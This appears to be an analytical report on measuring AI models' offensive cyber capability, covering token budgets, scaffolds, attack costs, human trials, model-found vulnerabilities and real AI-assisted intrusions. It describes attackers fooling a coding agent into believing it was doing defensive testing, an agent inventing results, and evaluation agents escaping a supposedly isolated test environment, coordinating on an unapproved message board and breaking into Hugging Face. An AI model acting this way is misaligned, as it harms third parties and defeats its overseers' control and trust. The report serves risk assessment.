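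Average step counts contain more information than counts of completed runs, but they do not show whether growth is exponential or linear. On The Last Ones, the average with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps to 9.8 in 18 months. Those two endpoints fit a doubling about every seven months and a steady gain of 0.45 steps a month equally well. Neither trend could continue beyond 32 steps. The later steps also take people about three times as long, so a constant number of extra steps would not mean a constant amount of extra work.

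More ranges would help if evaluators reported their results in a comparable way. OpenAI has 15 internal ranges but counts one as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, so its pass rates are not comparable with AISI's counts of completed runs. When Epoch AI built its cyber index, it could use average step counts from The Last Ones but had to leave out Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower, because AISI had published only the number of completed runs. AISI had only two ranges in May 2026 and did not use them to calculate time horizons.

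The ranges do provide a check on expert expectations. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber progress that year, and the models still exceeded them. This suggests that capability grew faster than well-informed specialists expected, though the router error made the range easier than AISI thought.

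## What computing budget and cost per attack change

AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens on a cyber range, 40 times the 2.5 million it allows on a short hacking task. With more tokens, a model can try more ideas, check its work and recover from mistakes. Its score and the measured growth rate therefore both depend partly on how much the evaluator is willing to spend.

### How scores rise with tokens

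Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely helped, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a failure. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests by AISI and Irregular of models released before and during November 2025. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

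Each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens.

The relationship was similar on AISI's ranges. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps of The Last Ones to about 16, which is consistent with that maximum and equals a little under two extra steps per doubling of the budget. At a fixed 10 million tokens, new models had added about eight steps over 18 months. The tenfold increase in budget therefore added more steps than a year of new models, and it required no extra skill from the person running the attack.

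In later tests, described in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability, whereas Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average, with less of the range left to complete. On the short tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

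Larger budgets also lengthen time horizons. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with five times the tokens. That increase equals about 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent pace in the Lyptus study.

Some of that gain may have come from giving the model a second attempt. According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts, even without a larger budget. Models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so luck probably explains only part of the increase, but the 10.5-hour figure does not isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

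### How a cap affects the trend

Longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the human time for 78 hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each one. It does the same for 211 of METR's software tasks. The relationship was roughly:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1

A task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Under a fixed cap, models run out of tokens on the longest tasks first, and the evaluator records those runs as failures. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

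Individual models can differ widely from this average. Mythos Preview, for example, solved all of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more within 2.5 million tokens. Newer models also tend to need fewer tokens for the hacking tasks they can solve, so a token cap that stops one model may not stop a later one.

Even so, the cap makes a large difference to measured horizons:

| Measurement | Smaller budget | Larger budget | Increase |
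|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% horizon (Lyptus) | 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens | 10.5 hours at 10 million | 3.4 times |
| One recent frontier model, 80% horizon (AISI) | About 40 minutes at 2.5 million | About 4 hours at 50 million | 6 times |
| Current frontier, 80% horizon (AISI) | About 2 hours at 2.5 million | About 14 hours at 50 million | 7 times |

A larger token budget makes the trend steeper, because newer models' performance improves by a larger factor than older models' does. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A 60% faster rate would shorten the 4.7-month doubling time to 2.9 months, which means 17-fold growth in a year instead of 5.9-fold. This is only an illustration, because AISI measured the 4.7 months over a different period.

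The steeper trend is also less certain than the one it would replace, because a 14-hour horizon is longer than AISI's longest task. AISI used a fitting method that limits extreme results, but its estimates at 50 million tokens still depend on few failures among the longest tasks. The direction of the effect is better established than the 60% figure.

Raising the budget with each new generation of models would create the opposite problem, overstating how fast capability grows. Suppose an evaluator tested the model in the table's second row at 2.5 million tokens, then tested the same model a year later at 50 million. Its horizon would rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours, an apparent doubling every 4.6 months, although the model had not changed. That is almost exactly the growth rate AISI measured across frontier models at a fixed budget.

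AISI now tests every model at several budgets, which avoids both errors. A fixed budget is the right way to measure whether models are improving. But what attackers could do depends on what they can afford, and the same amount of money buys more tokens as prices fall. AISI and Lyptus set their caps in tokens, so their trends leave out any growth in capability that comes from cheaper computing.

### What the scaffold contributes

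The software around a model causes a similar difficulty. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues tried to separate the software's contribution from the model's in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). They wrote a C program of about 550 lines with nine planted vulnerabilities, and built their agents on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The full system also searched the code for known risky patterns and ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared, while a standard tool watched for memory errors. It found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes. Without the pattern search and the prepared inputs, the same model triggered none of them, though it identified two of the faulty lines.

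The perfect score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on other software, because the researchers refined it over five versions against the same nine flaws. At one stage, their code produced a false 100% by reading the answers from comments in the program. The gap between the two configurations is more informative. Conventional bug-finding methods found nearly all the flaws, and another component also found the one flaw credited to the model. A scaffold can therefore make a very weak model look capable. The researchers did not vary the size of the model, so the experiment can't show how much of a frontier model's performance comes from its scaffold.

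Riegler and colleagues cite some evidence about stronger models from AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for better scaffolds. With the model held fixed, scores on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked scaffolds. That is a 16-fold difference in the odds of success, larger than the tenfold improvement on AISI's apprentice tasks in two years. But it compares the best scaffold with the worst, and a competent evaluator would not start from the worst. The gain of nearly ten percentage points that AISI staff achieved in two weeks is probably a better guide to what tuning a reasonable scaffold adds.

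Scaffolds affect trends in the same way as budgets. If an evaluator keeps one simple scaffold, the results are comparable but may understate the newest models. If the evaluator uses the best scaffold available each year, as Irregular did for its hard tasks, the trend includes improvements in scaffolds as well as in models. A model also can't use a very large token budget well unless the scaffold condenses its earlier work.

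AISI could not say precisely how much of the benefit of larger budgets came from scaffolds and how much from models. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so better scaffolds alone can't explain the difference.

### Cost per run and per success

Even large token budgets cost little per attempt. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs on short tasks cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and less with leading open-weight models. Evaluations become expensive because they require many tasks and several runs of each, while an attacker may need only one successful run.

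Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For a large number of runs, this equals:

cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

Help Net Security reports that on Zero Energy, AISI's hardened company network, the median solution cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Diario TI says these figures are based on public prices. The newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. Both models cost about $10 to $11 per hour of running time, so most of the saving seems to have come from the newer model finishing sooner.

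All 12 GPT-6.2 Astra runs succeeded, so its cost per success is about $168, if the median cost per run is close to the average. With only 12 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78%, which would raise the cost per success to $215. On a network where only a quarter of runs succeeded, it would be $672, or more if failed runs cost more than successful ones.

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. It was the best result of 12, so an attacker could not count on that price. The biggest change in cost came earlier, when GPT-6 Astra solved the range for $429. Two months before that, GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it, so no price for success was known.

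A smaller token budget per run can use fewer tokens per success, even if more runs fail. Almost every run fails if the budget is very small, but a very large budget wastes tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, the smaller budget would take 40 million tokens per success (2 million / 0.05) and the larger one 167 million. The real gap would be smaller because successful runs stop early.

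Many short attempts therefore suit an attacker with thousands of similar targets. They work less well against a single target than the formula predicts, because repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that splitting a budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the agent's actions changed a persistent environment, as they do in an intrusion. It tested this on software and mathematics tasks, but the same reasoning should apply to hacking.

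### Whether skilled attackers are still scarce

Most small companies have never had to withstand an expert attacker. According to Irregular's *Offense at Scale*, a software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from a targeted expert intrusion mainly because the few people capable of one have more valuable targets. Irregular calls this "attacker scarcity" and argues that cheap AI is ending it. Even if models only speed up the steps that used to require a specialist, each attacker can pursue more targets. Large organisations would face more attempts too, and their analysts could struggle to investigate all the alerts.

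RAND's finding that agents let novices solve hard CTFs supports Irregular's claim that expertise has become cheaper. Irregular's evidence is similar test results, including one from a task that requires forging digital signatures. Irregular gives no figures on the number or cost of actual attacks, so its argument depends on the other costs of an attack being low or falling.

Access is one of those costs. The models began inside Zero Energy's network, so the $168 does not include getting in. Suppose a foothold in a real company costs $2,000, an invented figure, and the attacker loses it whenever a run fails. The cost per success is then:

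(cost of foothold + cost of run) / success rate

When access is expensive, a more reliable model helps an attacker much more than cheaper tokens do. At a 25% success rate, cutting the cost of a run from $429 to $168 lowers the expected cost of a successful attack by 11%, from $9,716 to $8,672. Doubling the success rate to 50% then halves that cost to $4,336.

Models may also make access cheaper by finding new vulnerabilities. In Irregular's tests on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successful runs also cost substantially less than Sol's when Irregular assumed the same price per token for both models. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest tier. Phishing and stolen passwords remain common ways to gain access, and these results don't show whether AI has made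 them cheaper.

Stealth has improved much less than other skills. In Irregular's short tests, scores on evading detection rose from 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 52% for GPT-6 Astra, while scores on vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% to 100%. The tests include only 22 challenges across three categories, so a small change in evasion could have gone unnoticed. Still, the evasion scores show no gain as large as the one Irregular found on its longer operations.

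Speed could partly make up for poor stealth. The security firm Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days (cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted about a twentieth of that. However, the 14-day median includes intruders who took care to stay quiet, and defenders might notice a noisier model within hours. A fast, noisy attacker would be a greater threat to a company that nobody monitors at night or at weekends than to one with staff who respond at any hour.

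After stealing or encrypting files, a criminal still has to negotiate with the victim and collect the payment without being caught. A gang that can break into a hundred companies at once may not be able to negotiate with all of them. AI may help with this work too, but neither the ranges nor the short tasks measure that. Spies don't need a ransom, but someone still has to decide which stolen documents matter.

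These costs limit how far cheap attempts can increase the number of attacks, but small companies still can't assume they are too unimportant to attract skilled attackers. An attack is profitable when the expected gain exceeds its full cost, so any fall in that cost makes some smaller targets worthwhile. These are likely to include companies with exposed systems, little monitoring and data they can't do without.

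## Evidence from real software, real attacks and human trials

### RAND's two studies

RAND, a US research institute, gave people a set of hacking challenges and let half of the participants use AI. Hardly anyone completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. RAND later gave the same challenges to AI agents, which solved all of the harder ones.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the first study, a randomised controlled trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 novices and technical people attempted three attack chains. Half had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Overall, this access made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain.

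The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. If about half of the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 did not, and the margin of error on the difference between them could be as wide as 22 points. The harder chains provide even less evidence, because almost everyone failed them.

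Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helped more with basic skills and the motivation to continue than with the attack as a whole. Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half had at least one request refused, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times.

For its second study, RAND gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total.

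The models were newer, and they now did the work themselves instead of advising a person. Someone using a chatbot has to understand its advice, enter the commands, report the results and decide whether to persist after a failure, and may get discouraged. An agent does all of these steps itself. Because RAND changed both the models and how they were used, the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would help to separate the two effects.

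The second study also included no novices. RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves, using simple prompts that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when programs stopped responding. A novice could plausibly do the same, but a trial would have to confirm it. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made on the target, so a fresh attempt might have cost more.

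Other evidence suggests that skilled people benefit most. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day contest run by Hack The Box, a security training company, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams were much more productive with agents, but less-skilled teams did worse with them. The organisers didn't assign agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes research that likewise found that AI coding assistants mostly help criminals who are already skilled.

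These findings are compatible with RAND's. The user's skill hardly matters if an agent can finish a task alone. But if the agent gets stuck or pursues a false lead, someone has to notice and redirect it, which a novice may be unable to do. As agents improve, they should be able to finish more tasks alone.

### Unknown flaws in real software

The best evidence that progress extends beyond tests comes from zero-days. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by 22 May.

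Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published more detail about what happened to those findings:

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 |
| Of these, high or critical by the model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, according to the checks | 1,587 |
| Real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
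| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking, and Anthropic did the rest. About 9% of the checked findings were not real vulnerabilities, and another 28% were real but less serious than the model had estimated. If the unchecked findings are of similar quality, the scan has found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. The number would be lower if the reviewers checked the most convincing findings first. For some of the 530 flaws reported to maintainers, only the model had assessed the severity, because some maintainers asked for unchecked findings.

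Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real, because Mozilla's developers had to spend time making them. But the increase does not show how fast the models' capability grew, because the number of flaws found also depends on how much code a team searches and how many runs it pays for.

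Mythos Preview could exploit at least some of the flaws it found. It found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" from Anthropic, because developers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities and Anthropic would not release details. Only 14% of the reported high or critical flaws had a patch. Anthropic says that most were still within the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before it is published, that developers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

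This explains the low number of patches but does not address Schneier's complaint about secrecy. Until the details are public, outsiders have to rely largely on Anthropic's totals. The two-week average it reports for patching a serious flaw may be especially misleading. If it covers only flaws that already have a patch, it leaves out the slowest cases.

Later models, including GPT-6 Astra, also found unplanted flaws in real products during Irregular's FrontierCyber tests. But success on a test company's challenges is weaker evidence than finding flaws that a program's own developers have confirmed and fixed.

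### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attackers had begun delegating work to agents well before Mythos Preview. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the attackers built software around the agent and convinced it that it was doing defensive testing. The agent then carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data, while people made a few key decisions. A small number of the intrusions succeeded.

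If the 80–90% referred to working hours, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. The true gain was probably smaller. The agent exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work.

Independent analysts pointed out that the hacking tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. The campaign was new in its coordination and number of targets, not in the quality of the individual attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski also suspect that AI companies in general publicise their models' dangers partly to attract attention and investment. That is a reason to be cautious about the 80–90% figure, which is Anthropic's own estimate. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the campaign happened, because the disclosure also revealed that attackers had got past Anthropic's safeguards.

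At the time of the campaign, no model could complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated company network, by itself. Real attackers did not need that ability, because they could choose their targets, correct the agent's mistakes and accept a high failure rate. Tests of fully autonomous attacks can therefore understate what people can do with the same model.

Others have since reported similar operations. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies within nine days around New Year 2026, with an AI agent's help at every stage. ITPro cites a claim by CrowdStrike, another security company, that a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The rise from 30 targets to more than 200 is not a growth rate, because the companies that reported the two figures may count different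 things as an attack, and both figures include failed attempts.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and thought the test environment was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

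METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. It said about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

The break-in provides some evidence that tests on simulated networks don't, because those tests start with the model already inside. Agents got from a test environment into another company's live systems without a human attacker directing them. But this was a single incident involving hundreds of agents, so we can't infer from it how often one agent would succeed against a typical company. The agents also did not stay hidden. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

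Woodward and Rogoyski reject the claim, made in much of the press coverage, that the models had "gone rogue". They think the models followed an instruction to find complex routes through a computer system, and that OpenAI had failed to enforce any limits. METR found that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. This disagreement matters for judging the models' inclination to attack, which AISI studies by simulating unsanctioned attacks. It matters much less for judging their capability, because the agents got in whatever their reasons were.

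### The operation against Taiwan

In August 2026, the Israeli company Dream reported on an online archive of 1,395 of the attackers' own files, which recorded a four-day hacking operation in early July. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, up to eight AI agents worked in parallel. They mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. If one approach failed, another agent searched the internet for an alternative.

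Dream did not name the victim, but Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that AI-assisted attacks had targeted its government. The ministry described a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents (*Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026), and said the affected bodies had "handled" the incident (AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, 2026). Its monitoring teams had noticed the activity in July, before Dream published its findings (SecureWorld, *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*, 2026).

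Two sources therefore support the claim that AI agents played a substantial part in the attack. The evidence that it was fully autonomous is weaker. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* quotes a security executive who prefers "near-autonomous", because people chose the targets, set the goals and built the system. Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky told Inc. Russia that the published material showed a high degree of automation but didn't prove that people played no part at any stage. Denis Kuvshinov of Positive Technologies usefully suggested judging autonomy by whether anyone made decisions after the system had started, such as which server to attack next.

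The attackers' identity is also uncertain. Dream thought a link to China was highly probable because the attackers communicated in Simplified Chinese, but neither Dream nor Taiwan formally blamed a country.

The case offers little evidence of how fast frontier models are improving. Dream could not identify the model behind the agents, so it may not have been a frontier model. The agents also relied on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and unprotected interfaces, and there was no sign that they had successfully exploited an unknown vulnerability. They later targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, but Inc. Russia notes that Dream gave no evidence of successful break-ins there.

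### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

AI's role is much less certain in the November 2026 attack on the UK Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. The department detected the incident on a Thursday night and took some of its services offline. Two days later, it confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). It had found no evidence that personal data was compromised, and it did not say who was responsible.

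On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* points out that the government had not identified any tools or methods, and that his assessment was not a completed forensic finding. Burnham presumably had access to confidential briefings, so his statement is some evidence that AI was involved. But investigators had been working for only a few days, and he used the attack to support his argument for keeping humans in control of AI. Until investigators publish more, we can learn almost nothing from the case about what models can do.

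### Automated attacks on ordinary weaknesses

The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Many of them used frameworks that coordinate several agents to probe internet-connected systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* explains that these frameworks began as legitimate security-testing software and that criminals often combine them with open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The research company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, though some probably belong to legitimate testers.

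According to the NCSC, these attacks exploit easy targets such as default passwords and misconfigured systems. The tools make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but do not give attackers abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. So far, AI has mainly changed the number and cost of documented attacks, whereas the most impressive test results involve new vulnerabilities and hardened networks. Some attackers may be using those more advanced skills undetected, but many do not need them while simpler methods still work.

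### What the national figures can show

The number of serious incidents in the NCSC's annual figures more than doubled in one year and fell sharply in the next, rather than rising steadily as one might expect if AI had already made serious attacks much more common. In 2024, the NCSC received almost 2,000 reports of attacks, 90 of them significant, according to TechRider.ro's *Atacurile cibernetice asupra Marii Britanii se intensifică pe fondul dezvoltării AI*. TechRepublic's *'A Call to Arms' as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the NCSC handled 429 incidents in the following year and classed nearly half as nationally significant. In the year to August 2026, it received 1,831 reports, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant.

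The number of nationally significant incidents fell by about 60% in the latest year, while AISI's estimate implied that time horizons were growing nearly sixfold a year. The incident figures include attacks made without AI, and they depend on how many attackers are active, which targets they choose, how good the defences are, how many victims report attacks and how the NCSC classifies incidents. A change in any of these could hide the effect of better models, so the fall doesn't show that AI was making the country safer.

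Even a substantial effect could be hard to see in such small numbers. If serious incidents were independent events averaging 80 a year, the total could easily change by about 25 from one year to the next by chance. Even if everything else stayed the same, AI would have to raise the total by about 30% before the change stood out. In practice, one successful criminal group can cause several incidents, so the totals vary even more.

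The number of warnings sent to organisations can rise even if attackers do nothing differently, because more organisations may have signed up to receive them. The NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks, notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, but techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment in the service rose by 52% in a year.

The annual figures also end in August 2026, just before the NCSC saw the rise in AI-assisted attacks, so they can't show whether those attacks led to more serious incidents.

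The NCSC's forecasts rely on judgement. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it considers AI highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but unlikely to change attackers' goals. According to IBTimes UK, the NCSC also thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028. In June 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said he expected attackers to use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

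In an earlier assessment covering the period to 2027, the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient, and so increase the frequency and intensity of cyber threats. The latest year's fall in serious incidents is slight evidence against the predicted rise in frequency, but not against the predicted gain in efficiency, because attackers could become more efficient while victims reported fewer serious incidents.

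### Gains for defenders

Defenders can use the same skills, and they have an advantage because one patch can protect everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to exploit the flaw separately on each target. Mozilla's 271 fixes therefore improved security, even if no attacker would have found most of those flaws.

The benefit depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws models find. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 455 serious open-source flaws that were still unpatched and had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. At an illustrative rate of 75 fixes a month, maintainers would need about 17 months to clear this backlog, even if the model found nothing more. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, but finding flaws faster than people can fix them does not immediately make software safer, especially once attackers have a similar model.

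Companies can patch vulnerabilities faster in code they control, because open-source fixes have to go through volunteer maintainers. In the first three weeks of an Anthropic service for businesses, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own software. In June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

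Governments have started to use frontier models in the same way. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC found hundreds of potential problems in government code, though some may not have been real. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers used models to look for misconfigurations in their own cloud systems. Finding misconfigurations may do more to stop current attacks than finding zero-days, because automated frameworks exploit easy targets such as misconfigured systems.

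Responding to an attack is harder to automate. An attacker can let an agent try something that might crash a machine, but a hospital or a bank can't take that risk with its own systems. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, called this an "inconvenient truth" and warned that automated defence might struggle to keep up. He recommended starting with low-risk tasks, such as advising a human analyst, and researching how to prove that an automated action is safe.

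These gains will not reach everyone equally. A software company that owns its code and employs security staff can use a better model to fix flaws within days. A small business that depends on old systems has to wait for its suppliers' patches, and may not install them when they arrive. According to techUK, the NCSC sees organisations that defend themselves with AI pulling further ahead of those with poor security. Better models could therefore make well-defended organisations safer while making attacks on poorly defended ones cheaper.

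## How investment feeds cyber capability

Most investment in frontier AI pays for models that write software and do office work, but it may also make models better at hacking. The money buys chips and data centres, which developers use to train models and to run experiments on how to train better ones. The new models are better at programming and at carrying out long tasks as agents, and they can also use those skills to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

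Company accounts document the first link well. The later links are harder to establish, because spending and models' cyber skill have both risen so fast that many explanations fit the data.

### From spending to training

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet, the four largest operators of data centres, spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to a Financial Times count. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. The plans had barely changed by late October, when *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the total at $720–740 billion. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter alone, which Fitzgerald says was 84% of their spending for all of 2024. That puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion, so spending rose about 1.6-fold in 2025 and was on course to rise 1.8-fold in 2026.

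Computing power has grown faster than spending because chips have improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If spending grows 1.8-fold a year, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power as it did the year before. The 1.4 figure is rough because capital spending also covers buildings and some equipment unrelated to AI.

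Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. For AI models in general, it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending and less of it to better hardware.

Training computation can grow faster than the supply of chips for two reasons, neither of which can last indefinitely. First, the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth in training computation would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year (5/1.4). Second, the leading developers have been taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out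 that once OpenAI and Anthropic hold a much larger share, their growth will depend on total chip production, which is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

Developers also get more out of each unit of computation as their methods improve. Multiplying training computation by this gain gives effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the gain from better algorithms at about 3.5-fold a year, close to an earlier estimate by other researchers. The 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, partly because the method is indirect. Whitfill and colleagues calculate how much of the growth in METR's time horizons on software tasks should have come from added computation alone, then attribute the rest to algorithms. Anything else that improved models, such as better training data, therefore counts as algorithmic progress.

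Developing better algorithms also takes computing power, because researchers have to test them. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or answering users. Counting only the final training run therefore leaves out most of the computation a developer uses to improve its next model.

### How coding agents pay for the next round

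Anthropic's accounts, which it published in October 2026 before going public, show how quickly customers can replace investors in funding research. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, and attributes the company's rise to an early focus on training its models to write code. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* names the coding agent Claude Code as a main source of the growth.

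The table compares the first half of 2025 with the first half of 2026, in billions of dollars. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, except those in the last row, which are the article's percentages multiplied by the revenue.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
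| Computing for paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Computing for training, research and internal use (minimum estimate) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | 0.02 | 10.8 |

In early 2025, investors paid for almost all of the $1.2 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and its own use. A year later, that spending was five times as large, and customers' payments would have covered all of it with nearly $5 billion left over. Salaries and other research costs exceeded that remainder, leaving an operating loss of $693 million over the half-year. The company made its first operating profit, of close to $1 billion, between April and June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

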